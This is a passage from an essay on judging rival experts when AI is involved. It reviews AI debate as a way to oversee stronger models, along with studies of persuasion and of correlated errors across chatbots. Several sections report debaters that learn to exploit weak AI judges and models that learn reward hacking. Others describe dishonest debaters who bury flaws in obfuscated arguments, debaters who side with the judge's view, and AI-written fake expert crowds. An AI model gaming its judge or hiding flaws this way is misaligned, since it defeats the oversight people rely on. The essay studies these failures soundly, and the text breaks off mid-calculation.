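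The main evidence on the other side comes from de Wynter and Yuan's *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025). They collected 51 text debates, most of them between a person and a language model, and turned them into audio with two similar male voices so that the model's polished writing wouldn't give it an advantage. Of the fifteen listeners, five didn't know AI was involved, five knew that at least one debater was an AI, and five knew which debaters were AIs. Listeners in the first group said they had changed their position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent in the second and 35 per cent in the third.

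With five people in a group, one or two unusually stubborn listeners could produce a gap like that. Listeners also reported changing their positions much more than their ratings showed. The ratings shifted slightly in the first group and not at all in the others. But the comments fit the figures, since people who knew or suspected AI was involved criticised its arguments more.

Even if suspicion makes people more critical, it might not make them more accurate. A listener who believes AI-written arguments half as often, whether they are true or false, will be misled less often but also corrected less often, and the arguments that convince her will be no more likely to be true than before. Suspicion would help her choose between experts only if it reduced the effect of bad arguments more than that of good ones. The debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether cats are better than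 dogs, so they can't show whether it does.

These debates raise a problem for anyone who wants to rely on who won. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some debaters were AI systems, scored every debate. They agreed closely about whether the debaters gave relevant reasons and answered counterarguments (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less about who had won (0.41). Goldman had lopsided exchanges in mind, while many of these were close, and the annotators called about a quarter of them draws. Still, if trained people can agree that points received answers and disagree about the winner, two jurors may well watch the same witnesses and trust different ones.

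### From one persuader to two experts

Nearly all of these experiments had one speaker talking privately to one listener, which differs in several ways from a layperson choosing between rival experts. The listeners were mostly paid volunteers chatting by text with strangers. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years may respond differently to a chatbot that disagrees with him. The 2026 experiments also put the human speakers at a disadvantage by not letting them paste in prepared text. This kept the comparison clean, but an expert writing a report has no such restriction.

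The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the policy experiments rate the proposals again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. The fading is reassuring about an election a year away, unless voters talk to such systems every week. It doesn't help a juror who has to vote within days of hearing the last witness, or a patient who must sign a consent form this week.

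The biggest difference is that nobody in these conversations was there to object. In the conspiracy experiments, participants heard the AI's case for a theory, learned that it had misled them, and then talked to another copy that rebutted its false claims. This correction lowered their belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers had told these participants which speaker to distrust. An expert who accuses a rival of making things up has only his own word to offer, and the rival can make the same accusation.

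## Whether an equally able AI opponent makes argument informative again

Researchers have also tested what happens when a second, equally able AI system argues back. In an AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The method was proposed in 2018 to help people train AI systems on questions that people can't check for themselves, so the judge is in much the same position as Goldman's layperson.

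If both experts have equally good AI help, the help favours neither of them. If the expert who is right wins a share p of these contests, a win has a likelihood ratio of p / (1 − p). When p is 50 per cent, the ratio is 1, and a juror learns nothing from who wins, just as when a single AI system argues for whoever asks. When p is 80 per cent, the ratio is 4, so a win is four times as likely for an expert who is right as for one who is wrong. A layperson therefore needs to know whether being right helps one of two equally able debaters, and by how much.

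### The claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In its game, two debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. One debater wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

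They compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but if two champions play on from that move to the end, the amateur can count the score, and the result is some evidence about the move.

In another of their examples, Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can't count that far. Alice has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, so Bob picks a half to dispute and she splits it again. After twenty splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

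A debate like this turns an esoteric claim into an exoteric one. The judge checks a step herself, which is more than Goldman expected a layperson to get from disputing experts. But she still depends on Bob, because if he names the wrong half, Alice can win with a false total.

Irving and colleagues also prove a general result about a judge that can do only quick calculations and debaters that play perfectly with unlimited computing power. When the judge checks one argument with no opponent, it can settle questions whose correct answers have short proofs, a class called NP. When it hears a debate, it can settle every question in PSPACE, which includes questions such as who wins a long board game under perfect play. Real debaters have limited computing power and make mistakes, so the proof describes the best the format could achieve.

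Goldman's cue depends on how many points each expert rebuts, but a debater in Irving and colleagues' game needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent made ten other points. The debaters also choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, whereas a hired witness argues for the side that hired him.

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. They then let two AI players, one honest and one lying, take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. The liar had to name its false digit at the start, and when it could instead change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither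 player could lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

Irving and colleagues don't claim to have shown that lying is harder in general. They worry that people may keep their existing beliefs whatever the debaters say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives choosing a restaurant and comparing immigration policies as examples of debates in which a compelling lie, supported by misleading arguments, may beat the correct answer. Rival experts often disagree about questions closer to immigration policy than to a calculation such as counting primes.

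### Long arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and sometimes he can't. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this with another example about primes. Alice claims that an enormous number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors, which are so hard to find that a widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't say which without finding a factor.

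If Alice's opponent has to guess which one of ten parts is false at each of three stages, he will find the mistake in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge checks a step, finds it correct and sides with Alice. A true argument with many steps would look the same to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments had already arisen on their own in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

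Demanding the whole argument in writing doesn't solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short calculation, while the version a person could follow step by step is far too long for the system to produce. Debate is attractive because the judge needs to read only a small part of that version.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to change the debaters' tasks. Alice, the "prover", still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the "estimator", now only has to estimate how probable each smaller claim is, instead of finding the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks he got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward that increases with the size of his error.

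Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and also say that they can't all be true. Alice's conclusion needs all ten, so it gets no support even though each claim looks likely. Whichever claim she challenges is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way at the next stage, his estimate there will be off by about 1 point, so hiding it gains her almost nothing.

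The cost is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. They define this with a number, ρ (rho):

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × (the largest chance that any one part is wrong)

A conclusion that needs ten steps has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the upper bound on the conclusion's chance of being wrong is 100 per cent, which offers no reassurance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority would be overturned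 is at most 20 per cent, even if errors tend to occur together.

This mathematical result concerns idealised debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026. The estimator's workload in their proof also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each stage, so Alice can split her case into only a few parts at a time.

A juror can't run this procedure, but she can notice how an argument is built. A crash reconstructionist might estimate a car's speed with a forty-step calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The opposing expert may be sure the answer is wrong but unable to say which step is at fault. If neither expert can settle the dispute, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result is a reason to give the calculation less weight than a conclusion supported by several separate pieces of evidence.

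### Why early experiments hid a text from the judge

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge and questions whose answers the researchers already know. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. Several teams did this with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only the question and whatever the debaters chose to reveal.

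Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Longer debates worked better than consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where debaters quoted from the passage and judges could take part. Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge.

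The hidden text mattered because a genuine quotation gives the judge a fact that neither debater can invent. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on questions without a hidden text and found that it did not consistently beat asking the weaker model for the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same pattern. Part of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from the debaters finding the right passage, which doesn't require the judge to reason better.

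Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested how much the exchange between debaters contributed. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training lone advocates to be more convincing didn't raise it. But judges were nearly as accurate as in the debates, at 77 per cent, when two advocates argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters rarely refuted each other properly or the judge gained little from their refutations. Both possibilities count against Goldman's cue, which depends on who rebuts whom.

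If two specialists disagree about what is in a medical record, either can show the patient the page, as the debaters did with QuALITY. If they agree on what is in the record but disagree about what it means, their dispute is more like the experiments without a hidden text.

### Ninety-two people judge a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues relied on people's unfamiliarity with the subject instead of hiding a text from them. They picked ten technical topics, including nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of those found in nature. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true statement and one false one. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them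 and gave up.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote each turn at the same time, so neither had the last word. The researchers analysed judgements from 507 people across five experiments. The main result comes from 92 of them, who chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Another 80 went through consultancy, in which one copy of the model argued for an assigned statement and answered their questions.

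| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Judges who started right and switched | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Judges who started wrong and switched | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028, meaning that a change this large would be rare if debate had no effect). After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, which chance could easily explain. Yet consultancy raised confidence more than debate did.

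Calculations from the published percentages show that people in consultancy changed their minds about equally often whether they had started right or wrong (44 and 41 per cent), so a change of mind was no evidence that the new answer was right. In the debates, 35 per cent of those who started wrong switched, compared with 11 per cent of those who started right, a ratio of about 3.3. If a debate like these changed the mind of someone whose first guess was no better than a coin toss, she should be about 77 per cent confident in her new answer. That figure is rough because only 23 people switched.

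The overall verdict is weaker evidence. If a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time is equally reliable whichever side is right, the likelihood ratio of the verdict is 0.576/0.424, or about 1.36. A juror who learned only that such a judge had sided with witness A should become 57.6 per cent confident in A if she started at 50 per cent, and about 25 per cent confident if she started at 20 per cent. Seven such judges who all sided with A would take her from 50 to just under 90 per cent, but only if their errors were independent.

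Even the figure of 1.36 is uncertain. With 92 judges, the data are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47 to 68 per cent, which means a ratio from 0.9 to 2.1. The researchers' test compared the judges' answers with their own earlier answers, not with chance. The judges began below 50 per cent, probably in part because the researchers had made the false statements plausible, so about half of the gain only brought them up to chance.

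Judges could tell to some extent when the debate had helped them. In a larger group that included judges from the other debate experiments, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of the roughly one quarter who were at least 85 per cent confident. Confidence after consultancy can't be trusted in the same way, because it rose by 16 points while accuracy didn't improve.

### Several judges instead of one

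Trial courts use juries, and the researchers also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After the experiments, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 62.5 per cent of groups, up from 43.1 per cent before the debate. With more weight given to the votes of more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result for people in any of the experiments. A verdict that is right 65.3 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.88.

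We would expect much of this gain from majority voting alone. If three people are each right 57.6 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 61.3 per cent of the time. Discussion didn't improve accuracy in another experiment, in which groups of two to four people discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after. A real jury may deliberate for days, so we can't conclude much about trials from this result.

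A layperson could also ask an AI system to judge the debate, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Without any prompting about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be chance, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which almost certainly was not. The AI judges that started at around 85 per cent could probably answer many of the questions correctly without the debate, so it had less room to improve their accuracy and could still mislead them.

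Discussion could also mislead panels of AI judges. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with true beliefs about a topic and others with false ones, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three, 25.8 per cent of the judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up, while 17.7 per cent of those alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one. When panels had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Panels that mixed different models and personas did better, so asking the same chatbot three times is a poor substitute for asking three judges.

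### Judges and debaters with opinions of their own

Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each person a general question about the topic, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. Those who answered correctly improved from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent accuracy on the narrower question the debaters argued about. Those who answered wrongly improved more, from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but were still wrong more often than right.

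*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have much stronger views, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate again worked better than consultancy, but the gains for human judges were smaller than in their own experiment. That is less encouraging than the result on mirror molecules, because laypeople often already have a view on the disputes where they most need help. But the two studies differed in other ways, including how accurate their judges were at the start, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the strength of people's beliefs.

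An AI debater can have an opinion, in the sense that it may consistently favour one answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same. A smaller model then judged debates on those questions.

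Their finding that models persuade better when they defend what they believe supports Irving and colleagues' claim, since it suggests that insincere debaters are at a disadvantage. But Irving and colleagues also hoped that debaters free to choose their side would choose the truth, and when these models could choose after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side.

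The experiment also had another AI system compare pairs of arguments by the same model. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A layperson who reads single arguments and picks the best-written one might therefore pick the side the model doesn't believe. Because none of these questions has a known answer, the experiment can't show how often the debaters' beliefs were true.

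### What a critic has to add

A critic who knows no more than the judge can't help much. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) measured how much more a critic needs to know. In their debates, one AI system solves a programming or logic puzzle, a second says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker system decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike Carro's debaters, the critic is free to agree. They compared these debates with a version of consultancy in which the first system defends its solution unopposed.

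Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. Debate raised the judge's score, which averages how well it recognises correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might point out an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that input. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge reported the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. With only five pairings, the researchers treat this pattern as a hypothesis for future work to test.

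This distinction is close to Goldman's. A judge who works through the failing input has direct argumentative justification, while one who merely notes that the critic disagrees has only testimony. The results suggest that debate helps judges mainly by giving them direct justification. A layperson who can't check any of the critic's points is in the same position as the judges who gained nothing.

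Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement, and the judges did just as well. This suggests that hearing one good objection matters, but that further exchange between the experts adds little.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that giving the first debater a second turn helped only when they weakened the judge. They trained models through debate, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Models trained on such verdicts often learn to please the judge without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When they stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, one reply from an opponent helped, and a second turn for the first debater helped more.

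Like the weakened judge, a layperson knows too little to solve the problem alone, so later rounds may help her more than Elasky and colleagues' result suggests. But even the weakened judge was a language model working on problems with checkable answers.

Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and, by Carro and colleagues' summary, made them more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that if a judge repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, a dishonest debater may be able to win by relying on it. They think a panel of judges with different weaknesses could reduce the risk. Consistent with this, the panels made up of copies of one model performed poorly, and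 the mixed ones did better.

### Equal help and a shared format

Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. Researchers can easily arrange this in an experiment by running two copies of the same model. But rival experts choose their own AI help, and one may pay for the newest system while the other has an older one or thinks it improper to use any.

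A worked example shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that when both witnesses have the same help the one who is right wins 57.6 per cent of the time, and that when only one has help he wins 95 per cent of the time whichever side he is on. A juror thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that their help was equal, a 30 per cent chance that only A had any, and a 30 per cent chance that only B did. Then

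P(A wins, if A is right) = 0.4 × 0.576 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.530

P(A wins, if A is wrong) = 0.4 × 0.424 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.470

The ratio is about 1.13, so if A wins, she should be 53 per cent confident that A is right. She loses most of the little she could have learned from a fair debate.

A layperson can avoid this problem by asking two copies of one chatbot to argue opposite sides, with equal turns and a word limit, much as Carro and colleagues did. The copies will be equally able, but they will share gaps in their knowledge. If the model has learned a common mistake about back surgery, neither copy is likely to point it out. Irving and colleagues add that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed. Similarly, two copies of a chatbot can't tell a juror whether the SUV hit John O'Keefe if no surviving evidence shows it.

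The results of the laboratory debates also depended partly on their rules. In the digit experiment, the honest player won more often when the liar had to commit to one story. Carro and colleagues fixed both statements in advance and had the debaters write simultaneously, because their 2025 experiments had shown that the judge favoured whoever spoke second. A court could impose similar rules on written reports by giving both experts the same AI system, length limit and deadline, and then letting each reply once. But at trial, one side usually presents its case before the other, and lawyers choose most of the questions.

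Outside court, rival experts may never respond to each other. A patient with chronic pain may see two specialists weeks apart, and neither hears what the other told her. Judges in a study by Arnesen and colleagues did nearly as well with two advocates who argued separately as with a debate, but both advocates had read the same passage and had the same training.

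## What agreement and credentials are worth when sources copy one another

A patient whose two specialists disagree can ask more doctors. If nine out of ten side with one of them, she seems to have a good reason to do the same. American courts have long reasoned this way. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993, under the governing test, courts admitted scientific testimony only if the principle behind it had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several criteria for judges to weigh. Another is peer review, which also relies on the judgment of other experts.

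Goldman doubts that a view always deserves more weight because more people hold it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, so a rule that gives weight to every reliable person would count the guru's opinion again for each follower. Goldman finds this fault in a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which everyone a layperson respects pulls her opinion towards theirs. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from four people has no more reason to believe it than after hearing it once, if all four are repeating it uncritically.

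### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show what goes wrong. Suppose an expert, X, believes a disputed claim, H. The ratio for this piece of evidence is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, believes H too, the ratio for both opinions together is

P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) / P(X and Y believe H, if H is false)

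By the rules of probability, this equals the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

Y's opinion affects only this last factor. A blind follower of X always agrees with X, whether H is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinion 40 per cent of the time when H is true and 40 per cent when it is false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement helps a layperson only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

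Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is at least partly conditionally independent of X. A layperson sometimes has reason to think so. Y may have run a separate experiment, or may have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X never considered, and found that they failed. In either case, Y might have caught a mistake if X had made one.

Suppose a juror thinks H is as likely to be true as false, and X is right 80 per cent of the time. X's opinion has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so she should become 80 per cent confident. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which is 94 per cent. Now suppose instead that Y copies X nine times in ten and otherwise makes up his own mind:

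P(Y agrees, if X is right) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

P(Y agrees, if X is wrong) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

If Y agrees with X, her odds that X is right rise by a factor of only about 1.07, which raises her confidence from 80 to 81 per cent. About 22 copiers like Y would add as much as one independent expert. If Y disagrees with X, he must have been thinking for himself, so his dissent counts as much as an independent expert's and takes her back to 50 per cent.

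The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman a way to defend simply counting experts. He argued that when we know nothing about whether some factor matters, we may assume that it doesn't until we learn otherwise. A layperson who knows of no connection between two experts could then treat their opinions as independent, given the truth, and add them up. Goldman replies that the layperson usually does know something relevant. Experts in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert or group, even if they have never influenced each other, so the layperson should expect some dependence.

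Goldman still thinks a layperson can often follow a near-unanimous field. Scientists criticise one another, which gives the layperson some reason to presume they are partly independent. That presumption would fail if they formed their beliefs purely by negotiating with one another, as Goldman takes some sociologists of science to hold. The layperson also needs a reason to think each scientist somewhat reliable, and the best reason is past success she can verify. Levy's objection applies here too, since he doubts that outsiders can tell how much scientists in a field rely on one another.

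When the experts are more evenly divided, the smaller group may deserve more trust. Suppose a leader and a hundred followers who copy him disagree with three independent experts, and each person is right 70 per cent of the time. The leader and his followers count as one opinion, so the odds favour the three by about 5.4 to 1, which gives them an 84 per cent chance of being right. Goldman would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders than the scientists do.

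### How many opinions several chatbots are worth

Someone who gets the same answer from three companies' chatbots may feel that she has consulted three experts. Pollock's assumption would let her count them as three. Researchers can test this assumption for language models by giving hundreds of them the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, since accurate models will naturally agree on right answers. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared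 more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Two models can share more errors than random guessing would produce because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for how tempting each wrong answer was and still found more shared errors than chance would produce across 38 models and ten sets of questions. They also estimated how differently two models generate text by testing how much better a file-compression program does when it has both models' writing together. The excess of shared errors, on a scale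 where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The models' errors are therefore still partly independent, and more so between models that write differently.

To turn overlap into a number of opinions, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey statistics:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6.

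Others have run similar tests. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel on the same kind of sentence problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) covers everyday calculations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models' forecasts of whether 568 events would happen. The last two rows of the table come from applying Kohli's formula to the published correlations.

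| Source | Task | Answers | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Relations between sentences | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 30 | 1.65 |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Calculations | 5 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Spiro | Forecasts | 3 | 1.2 |

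Spiro's figure probably exaggerates the overlap. When an event happens, every cautious forecast turns out too low, so even two forecasters with nothing in common would err in the same direction. People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the sentence questions would be worth four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the models.

Agreement between models is still evidence. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 90.9 per cent of those answers were right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. But unanimity does not make an answer nearly certain. Nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of the questions they all agreed on, while these models were wrong on 9.1 per cent.

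Polling many models can be less accurate than asking one good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. But a layperson without the answer key doesn't know which model is best.

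She may do better to look for a different kind of source than for another strong model. When Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker ones whose errors were less similar, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. People are a different kind of source too. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports that pooling answers raised people's average score from 0.55 to 0.611 and language models' from 0.61 to 0.652. People gained more because their mistakes differed more, although the pooled models still scored higher.

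### Doctors who consult the same tool

The patient in the opening example wanted the opinions of human doctors, but they may have consulted the same software. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39 per cent of the US doctors surveyed reported using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13 per cent in 2024. In the same survey, 17 per cent, including some of the same doctors, reported using it to help with diagnosis. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, which makes one such tool, that 40 per cent of US doctors use it every day. The company has an interest in a high figure, but if the estimate is anywhere near right, there is a fair chance that two doctors a patient sees both use the same program.

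A randomised trial shows how much agreement a shared tool can create. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of them could use a language model. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 29 of the 34 students with the model (85.3 per cent) named the correct disease. Their agreement was worth little more than the model's own answer, since none of the students without the model named it.

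That answer happened to be right, but a model's answer can also be wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but did not improve specialists' results, and that biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit. The specialists may have relied more on their own judgement. If so, their agreement with the model would be worth more to a patient than a junior doctor's.

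A good tool can make each doctor more reliable while making a second opinion less useful. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80 per cent of the time, and a tool is right 90 per cent of the time. If every doctor adopts the tool's answer, a patient who sees one doctor has a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer instead of 80. A second doctor who agrees doesn't raise that chance, whereas two doctors who agreed after working alone would be right 94 per cent of the time. The patient also loses the warning that disagreement would sometimes have given her, because doctors who repeat the same tool agree even when it is wrong.

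It is hard to tell how far this has already happened outside medicine. Spiro looked for it on the forecasting website Metaculus, following 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the language models would later say, but they also moved towards what happened, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence from the models remained. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters who were more accurate than any model tested, so they had little reason to copy the models.

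The patient can ask each doctor whether they reached their conclusion before or after seeing the tool's answer. A doctor who made a diagnosis first and then found that the tool agreed has given a separate opinion. One who read the tool's answer first and then checked it against the scan and the blood tests has given a partly independent opinion, because the check could have shown that the answer was wrong.

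### One program posing as many experts

The doctors in these examples are at least different people. Online, one person can use a language model to write as a surgeon, a physiotherapist and several grateful patients. A layperson may do something similar in good faith by asking a chatbot to answer as a panel of specialists.

A model is still the same source when it plays a different expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a test in which several models labelled people's utterances while playing various experts. One model playing different experts agreed with itself at 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Different models playing the same expert agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64. The choice of model affected the labels more than the choice of expert did, so a layperson who asks one chatbot to play a panel of experts mostly gets one opinion.

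Sources that copy one another can also appear to agree more strongly than independent experts do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human specialists answered questions about research on microbes and cancer, and the models agreed with one another more than the specialists did. This may be partly because the models' longer answers covered more of the same points. A reader who took close agreement as a sign of expertise would have preferred the models for the wrong reason.

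Even a small suspicion of fakery does a lot of damage to a unanimous crowd. Suppose, with invented figures, that five strangers on a patients' forum all recommend surgery, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that they are independent. A reader who started undecided should be 88 per cent confident in surgery. Now suppose she thinks there was a 10 per cent chance, before she saw the posts, that one person had written all five with AI and would have recommended surgery whether or not it was the better treatment:

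P(five recommend surgery, if it is better) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵ = 0.170

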